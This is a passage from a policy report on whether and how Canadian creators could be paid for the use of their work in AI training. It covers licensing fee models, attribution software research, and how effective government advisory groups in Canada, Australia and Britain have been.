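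### Do Miller's two statements fit together?

Miller said in March that there was no "particular need" to open up copyright law and that creators must be paid properly. He reasoned that current law "does and should protect" people who create material, CFJC Today reported. His two positions are compatible if he is right about the law, which depends mostly on how judges interpret it.

| If the courts decide that | Can creators be paid without an amendment to the Act? |
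|---|---|
| Training needs permission and the Act covers the developer's copying | Yes, if they can discover which works the developer used |
| Training needs permission but the Act does not cover copying abroad | Only for training in Canada, unless foreign developers pay voluntarily |
| Fair dealing covers training | Not through copyright, unless developers choose to pay |

The Meta ruling has moved Canada towards the situation in the middle row. An appeal or a different ruling in British Columbia or Quebec could change this, but for now Miller cannot assume that existing law will make companies that train AI in the United States pay Canadian authors.

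Miller could also leave the Copyright Act unchanged and support a different law. For example, Parliament could require disclosure in an AI statute, or the government could tax AI services and give the money to artists. A tax would provide payment but would not require artists' permission, so it would meet only part of CDCE's demand. If ministers decided to amend the Act instead, Industry Minister Mélanie Joly would be responsible for the bill.

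### How the rules change the payment

A simple example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the rules. A company trains a music generator on 10,000 songs, of which 6,000 belong to a library of background music, 3,000 to a pop publisher and 1,000 to a publisher of Acadian folk songs. If the company needs licences, it pays $500,000 a year for all three catalogues.

Under a text and data mining exception, the company would owe the publishers nothing for the training itself, though it might still pay for clean recordings or accurate lyrics.

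Under opt-in licensing, the publishers could split the fee equally among the songs, at $50 each, or according to each catalogue's measured influence on the music the generator produces. Suppose the measured influence is 24% for the background music, 72% for the pop songs and 4% for the folk songs.

| Catalogue | Songs | Exception | Equal fee per song | Fee by measured influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
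| Background music | 6,000 | $0 | $300,000 | $120,000 |
| Pop | 3,000 | $0 | $150,000 | $360,000 |
| Acadian folk | 1,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |

The equal fee is easy to calculate and predict, but it pays the most to the owner of the largest catalogue, whether or not anyone wants music like it. It could also encourage people to fill catalogues with cheap AI-generated tracks. CDCE cited figures from Deezer, a streaming service, showing nearly 75,000 AI-generated uploads a day, and Deezer's count had reached nearly 90,000 by October 2026. A licence with equal fees would therefore need rules about which songs qualify.

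Paying by influence sends more money to the pop publisher, whose songs contribute most to what users request. Each pop song earns $120, and each other song earns $20. This seems fairer if payment should reflect commercial value. But if the government also wants to support French-language culture, it is less attractive, because songs in a regional tradition may earn little when most users ask for English pop.

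The folk publisher could refuse either offer. At $50 a song, the company would then pay $450,000 for the remaining 9,000 songs, and its generator would not be trained on the Acadian catalogue. Geist worries about this loss of Canadian content, but requiring consent means letting publishers refuse. A higher minimum fee for small catalogues might persuade the publisher to accept.

The publishers could compromise by dividing half the money equally and half by influence. The background library would receive $210,000, the pop publisher $255,000 and the folk publisher $35,000. If the publishers' contracts gave songwriters half of an equal fee, the writer of one song would earn $25 a year. No formula increases the total, so negotiating a larger one would matter more to most songwriters than the choice of formula.

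### Can software measure a song's influence?

Attribution technology is software that estimates how much each training work contributed to an AI-generated result. The most direct test would be to train the generator twice, once with a particular song and once without it, and compare how likely each version is to produce the same new track. Testing 10,000 songs this way would take 10,000 extra training runs, so researchers have developed estimates that require less computation.

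*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted one such method from statistics. Without retraining the model, a program estimates how giving a song slightly more weight in training would change the model's internal numbers, and how those changes would affect the new track. A song gets a high score if extra weight on it would make the model more likely to produce that track.

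Other software makes a trained model partly forget a generated track, then checks which training songs the model handles worse as a result. A simpler method compares the sound of the generated track with that of each training song. This does not require access to the model, but resemblance does not prove influence. Two songs can share a chord progression because both writers borrowed it from a third, and a generated track might resemble a record that the model's developer never used.

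The research does not yet justify dividing large sums by these scores alone. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that influence estimates were fairly accurate for small, shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones, and modern music generators are deep networks. Accuracy also varied with the result being examined, so a method could work well for one track and poorly for another.

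In *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*, Choi, Koo, Cheuk and colleagues (2025) applied the forgetting method to a model that turns written descriptions into music. They found that the method could work with a large training collection and tested how consistent its results were. This is encouraging, but software can consistently credit the wrong song. To know whether the scores are right, researchers need to check them against models trained without the songs in question.

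Duplicates cause a deeper problem. If the training data contains two nearly identical recordings of the same folk song, removing either one changes little because the model can learn the tune from the other. Both recordings may therefore receive a low score even though the tune mattered a great deal. Researchers can share the credit more fairly by testing many combinations of songs, but that takes far more computing.

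If the software in the example wrongly moved ten percentage points of influence from pop to background music, the pop publisher would lose $50,000 and the background library's income would rise by more than 40%. Neither could easily discover the error. Paying by catalogue would let some random mistakes cancel out, but it would not correct a consistent bias towards one type of music. The software also cannot credit a song that the developer leaves off its list of training data, so developers would still need to disclose what they trained on.

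### What the council could advise without a change in the law

The council could begin by asking the ministers to publish the government's position on a copyright exception for AI training. Marie-Julie Desrochers, CDCE's executive director, told CFJC Today that a clear statement against one would help a licensing market develop. She and Paul Deegan, head of the newspaper association News Media Canada, cited Australia's government as an example. A statement against an exception would not bind judges or a future government, but it would give developers less reason to postpone licensing in the hope that Parliament will soon make it unnecessary. Members who favour an exception could still ask for a decision, since uncertainty is bad for them too.

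Government purchasing may be the strongest tool available. Deegan wants companies on the federal supplier list to pledge not to use content without permission, and CDCE wants similar conditions on public support for AI developers. A purchasing contract can cover a model trained anywhere in the world, so it avoids the territorial limit that defeated the authors' claim against Meta. The council could recommend starting with disclosure, because officials might find few models to buy if they immediately demanded proof of permission for every work. They could ask each supplier to list its licensed collections and main sources of unlicensed material, and to name a contact for rights holders.

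The $50 million Creative Technology Program, which CDCE wrote covers five years, could pay for a licensing trial. A collecting society could offer a few thousand songs, with their owners' consent, to a Canadian developer for a fixed fee. The society would pay everyone equally at first, while researchers ran attribution software on the same songs. The researchers could also train small models with and without certain catalogues to check the software's scores. Publishers would then have evidence about the software's errors before using it to divide their income. Someone without a financial interest in the result should choose the software.

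The council could also publish a short guide to help community newspapers and small presses state their websites' terms of use clearly, set up machine-readable instructions not to copy, and record which crawlers visit. The news publishers argue that OpenAI accepted their terms by collecting their articles, but Sookman doubts that this always creates a contract. He asks, for example, whether the terms were conspicuous, including to automated crawlers, and whether the site gave machine-readable instructions against copying. A weekly newspaper could follow most of the guide in an afternoon, although a crawler might still ignore the instructions.

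Finally, the council could ask for the research that the heritage committee wanted Canadian Heritage to fund. A useful study would follow a sample of songwriters, illustrators and translators over several years and record what they earn from licences and how much work they lose to AI. It could also test how well major models handle Acadian French or Canadian history, which would show whether Geist's concern about missing Canadian content is justified. With those results, ministers could compare the cost of licensing with what it earns for artists, and Joly would have better evidence if the courts force the government to reconsider the Act.

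## Whether advisory groups of this kind change policy

The culture council can recommend purchasing rules, licensing trials and research, but it needs ministers and officials to act on its advice. Earlier advisory groups give some idea of how often they do. "Success" can mean several things, though, and each needs its own evidence.

### Four effects and how to recognise them

| What a group may do | What would show it |
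|---|---|
| Inform officials | Minutes or briefing notes in which officials learn something and later use it |
| Change a decision | A draft from before the advice, a different decision afterwards, and a stated reason for the change |
| Bring opponents to an agreement | A text that both sides accept in public and keep to |
| Give ministers cover for delay | Ministers citing the group's work as a reason to wait, on a question they have already put to others |

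Suppose officials plan to fund only AI tools whose developers license their training data, and Yves Jacquier of Ubisoft tells them that almost no tool would qualify. If they keep the condition anyway, he has informed them but not changed their decision. If they ask for disclosure instead, and a memo gives his warning as the reason, he has changed it. If he and Stéphanie Hénault, who represents book publishers, then settle the wording, the council has produced an agreement. But if the ministers put off the condition so the council can study it for another year, they may be using the council as an excuse for delay.

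Delay is the hardest of these to prove, because a minister who needs time behaves much like one who wants to avoid the subject. Repeated questions are a useful clue. The federal government asked about copyright and AI in 2021 and 2023, and heard about it again in Banff, so asking the culture council for its general views on AI training would add little. It would be new to ask the council to draft a disclosure clause for government contracts.

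### The AI Strategy Task Force

The main Canadian precedent is the AI Strategy Task Force, which Solomon set up in September 2025 to advise on the strategy that became AI for All. ISED divided the task force's 28 members among eight themes, which ranged from research to security but did not include culture. Solomon asked members to consult their networks, suggest "bold, practical" ideas and report back in November, according to Global News. ISED also held a 30-day public consultation in October.

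Solomon had promised the strategy by the end of 2025, The Logic reported, but it came out five months late. The government did not publish the Task Force's reports until early February. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Scassa noted that the public got no extension and argued that short deadlines favour people with time and resources.

Critics also objected to the membership. Twelve of the 28 members worked for companies or investment firms, while one came from a union and none from an arts organisation. The British Columbia Civil Liberties Association called the group "heavily skewed towards industry". In its open letter, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject "National Sprint" on AI Strategy*, the signatories asked ministers to rebuild the Task Force, extend the consultation to February 2026 and rewrite a survey they thought favoured business. They refused to take part and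 organised their own consultation. They accused the government of using consultation as cover for a plan it had already made.

More than 11,000 people responded to the official consultation. About 15% came from arts, entertainment and recreation, the third-largest group in ISED's *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*. ISED's summary included a call to modernise regulations to "protect creators", so officials were evidently aware of the concern. But the government had used AI to sort the responses, and according to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*, the summary included little about its data or methods, so readers cannot tell how many people wanted creators protected or what protections they wanted.

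The Task Force's own advice is easier to trace because the government published all 32 of its reports. BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force* covers the full 348 pages. Members mostly agreed that Canada was good at AI research, weak at turning it into business and short of computing power, but they disagreed more about remedies. The table compares some of their recommendations with the strategy that ISED published in June.

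| Member | Recommendation | Result in AI for All |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Bowling, University of Alberta | Expand the AI research chairs program | Adopted: from 130 chairs to nearly 200 |
| Sonia Sennik, Creative Destruction Lab | Make the government a strategic customer for Canadian AI | Adopted: it will be an "anchor customer" |
| Diane Gutiw, CGI | Fund a national AI literacy strategy | Partly adopted: a literacy initiative without an overall budget |
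| Ajay Agrawal, Creative Destruction Lab | Start five ambitious public projects, such as cutting healthcare waits | Partly adopted: a missions program, beginning with health |
| Michael Serbinis, League | Create three investment funds worth $9 billion | Partly adopted: a $500 million fund and possible use of a sovereign wealth fund |
| Mary Wells, University of Waterloo | Appoint an independent body to monitor the government's use of AI | Absent |
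| Taylor Owen, Centre for Media, Technology, and Democracy | Support journalists and creators who produce reliable information | Absent |
| Joelle Pineau, Cohere | Set up data trusts, which could cover creative works | Absent: the data projects are for health |

In this selection, ideas for building up research and business did better than ideas for oversight or culture. That fits the critics' complaint, but it does not prove that industry members persuaded the government. Solomon chose the members and may have appointed people who agreed with him. The open letter's signatories noted that he had already spoken of moving away from "over-indexing" on preventing harm. Some matches were also easy to make, since the research chairs already existed and few politicians oppose shorter hospital waits.

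The government's decisions have only partly matched its advisers' recommendations. Owen wanted online harms legislation to cover AI platforms, and ISED promised online safety laws that would make chatbots safer, but it did not adopt his proposed Digital Safety Commission. David Naylor of the University of Toronto advised against new agencies and structures for AI, but the government has since created new advisory bodies, including the National Council and the culture council.

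### From Banff to the strategy

Participants at the Banff summit had less time to influence the strategy, which came out 11 weeks later. The proposals below are from the Government of Canada's report on the summit.

| Proposal in Banff | What ISED put in AI for All | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fund the cultural sector's experiments with AI | A $50 million program to help creators use AI | Adopted, with few details |
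| Support Indigenous-led AI based on consent and data sovereignty | Support for Indigenous-led projects and self-determination, but no budget | Partly adopted |
| Give the cultural sector access to Canadian computing power | A public supercomputer and cheaper computing for smaller businesses, with no share reserved for culture | Partly adopted |
| Label AI-generated content and disclose training data | Work on watermarks, but no duty to disclose training data | Partly adopted |
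| Explore collective licensing for AI training | Nothing | Absent |

A match between a proposal and the strategy does not show that the proposal influenced it. Solomon told participants at the summit's opening that its three themes already aligned with the emerging strategy, so some proposals may match because officials planned the summit around ideas they intended to adopt anyway. The organisers also finished their report after the strategy came out, so ISED's writers could have used notes from Banff but not the report itself.

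Internal drafts would be better evidence. The summit probably helped create the Creative Technology Program if the program first appeared in a draft from April, beside a note about the discussions in Banff, but not if it was already in a draft from February. A researcher could request these drafts under Canada's access to information law, though officials can withhold some advice to ministers.

Supporters of licensing did not get their proposal into the strategy's first version, but they may still have influenced later decisions, including what Miller and Solomon are discussing now.

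### Australia's reference group

Australia set up a group specifically for copyright and AI, the issue that divides Canada's artists and AI developers. Mark Dreyfus, then Attorney-General, announced the Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Reference Group in December 2023. It had 61 members by April 2024, according to Copyright Agency's *Copyright and AI Reference Group (CAIRG) update* (2024). More than 80 organisations and individuals have now taken part or expressed interest, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Reference Group (CAIRG)*. They include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and organisations for authors, voice actors, visual artists and libraries. Canada's culture council includes neither a large model developer nor an authors' organisation.

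Drafting together would be difficult with so many participants, so a steering committee of 20 helps the department test ideas and refine its questions. In May 2024 the department sent all participants a questionnaire about the use of copyrighted works in AI. While the questionnaire was open, Google explained to participants how developers train language models, and the design company Canva described how it uses AI. The Attorney-General's Department (2024) published a report on the responses in September. It then asked which transparency problems needed urgent action, and published a summary of the answers in February 2025.

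The group clearly informed officials, but it is harder to show that it changed a decision. On 26 October 2025, two days before the group met, Australia's new Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, ruled out a text and data mining exception. In her release, *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*, she described the decision as support for creators and did not credit the group. The group's earlier work may have contributed to the decision, but creators could also lobby ministers directly.

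Rowland then gave the group three narrower questions:

- Should Australia create a paid collective licensing system for AI in its Copyright Act, or leave licensing voluntary?
- How should copyright apply to material made with AI?
- Could a small claims forum make it cheaper to enforce copyright?

This was a sensible way to use advisers, because the minister settled a basic political question and people who negotiate licences could concentrate on making them work. Participants gave their views between October and December, and the department is using them to prepare its advice to the government, according to IP Australia's *Key copyright policy priorities*.

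They did not produce a settlement. In mid-2026 the industry minister, Tim Ayres, said there would be "a stalemate if there's not leadership from government", according to Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI*. *Australia vs. AI* (Manfredi, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised creators the "strongest possible protection" in July. But in September, Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) reported that the government was considering letting developers train on local content.

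Rights holders wrote to Albanese in alarm at reported plans to protect developers from copyright claims if they paid into a fund or signed a set number of licensing deals, which the letter called a text and data mining exception "in all but name" (News/Media Alliance, 2026). The government had still not released a draft law when the Digital Creators Coalition (2026) wrote to Albanese on 2 November. Later that month a parliamentary committee found that creators must keep control of their work, according to APRA AMCOS's *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence*. Bansal (2026) wrote in *AI is learning from creators' work* that the committee had backed payment but that the hard question remained unanswered.

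Three years after Dreyfus created the group, Australia had ruled out a broad exception but had no new copyright law for AI. It is unclear who gained from the wait. APRA AMCOS, a music collecting society with a seat on the steering committee, said no major AI platform had asked for a licence in Australia in four years. Its members were losing possible income, though a law like the leaked proposals might have cost them more.

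Both sides also bypassed the group when more was at stake. Rights holders wrote to the Prime Minister, and their letter cites an ABC report that AI executives had met ministers. The culture council could have the same problem, since large companies and national associations can reach Miller or Solomon without a seat on it.

### Britain's working groups

In 2023 the British government's Intellectual Property Office brought rights holders and AI developers together to write a voluntary code of practice on copyright. The group was supposed to finish that summer, but in February 2024 the government announced that the members could not agree on an effective code. Each side may have thought it could do better elsewhere, with rights holders hoping to win in court and developers hoping for a more favourable law.

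In December 2024 ministers proposed a copyright exception that would let developers train AI on works unless the owners objected. Many musicians and authors protested. The following year Parliament passed a law requiring ministers to publish a report on copyright and AI, and an assessment of the economic effects, within nine months. Ministers also set up working groups with people from both sides. Because the legal duty fell on ministers, publishers and developers could not postpone the report by failing to agree.

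### Conditions that seem to help

These few cases cannot prove what makes advice effective, but they suggest some conditions to look for. The table compares the culture council with the Task Force and the Australian group.

| Condition | Task Force | Australian group | Culture council |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific question | Eight broad themes | Yes, several | None announced |
| A deadline | November 2025 | Yes, for the latest feedback | None announced |
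| Published advice | Yes, every report | Summaries of the first two rounds | No known plans |
| A duty on the government to reply | None announced | None announced | None announced |

Officials are more likely to be able to use an advisory group's answer if the question is specific. A group asked which records a music generator's developer should keep can respond with a list, but a group asked how AI can help culture may offer only general opinions. A deadline also helps, but only if the people it applies to accept it. The Task Force did most of its work in a few months, and the government then missed the deadline it had set for itself.

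Publishing advice lets outsiders compare it with results, as BetaKit's readers can for the Task Force. Publication may also make advice harder to ignore, but ministers can still ignore it, as the absence of Wells's and Owen's proposals shows.

A duty to reply is useful only if the reply is prompt and specific. An Australian Senate committee on AI finished its report in November 2024, and the Australian Government (2026) tabled its response 16 months later. The government wrote that it was working with stakeholders "to find solutions" on copyright, according to Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026). Canada's heritage committee asked for a response to its recommendations on AI, but none is readily available. A stronger rule would require ministers to accept or reject each recommendation and give reasons.

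None of these conditions makes opponents agree. To get agreement, ministers probably have to make disagreement risky for both sides. They could tell publishers and developers that officials will write a disclosure rule if the two sides have not agreed on one by June. Each side would then have to compare a compromise with a rule it might like even less.

Miller and Solomon could introduce all four conditions without legislation. For example, they could ask the council in January what a developer must disclose before the Creative Technology Program will pay for its tools. The council could publish its answer in April, and the ministers could reply within 60 days. If the council meets only every six months, as the Canadian League of Composers understood in March, a few members would have to work on the answer between meetings.

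### The case for informal advice

The culture council might also do useful work through informal advice. Suppose officials are designing a grant form that asks songwriters for a number only their publishers have. Margaret McGuffin of Music Publishers Canada could point out the mistake by phone, and the officials could fix it that afternoon, whereas a formal recommendation might arrive after the program had opened. But a researcher studying the council's influence would have no record of the call.

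People may also speak more frankly in private. Sean Power might admit that his company's attribution software handles some kinds of music badly, but be reluctant to say so in a public report. Officials may be more willing to show members an unfinished plan if the members will not publish a verdict on it. In Australia, the session with Google and Canva produced no recommendation, but it gave authors and publishers technical background for the questionnaire they were answering.

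As a continuing body, the culture council can also warn departments about problems in carrying out the strategy. According to ISED, the Task Force completed its mandate after the strategy's launch, so it cannot do this.

When a council gives advice informally, outsiders can't tell whether it is useful. Canadian Heritage could fix much of this by publishing a short annual list of the subjects the council raised and what officials did about each. If payment for the use of artists' work in AI training appeared three years in a row with no action listed, artists would know that the council had been heard but ministers had not acted.
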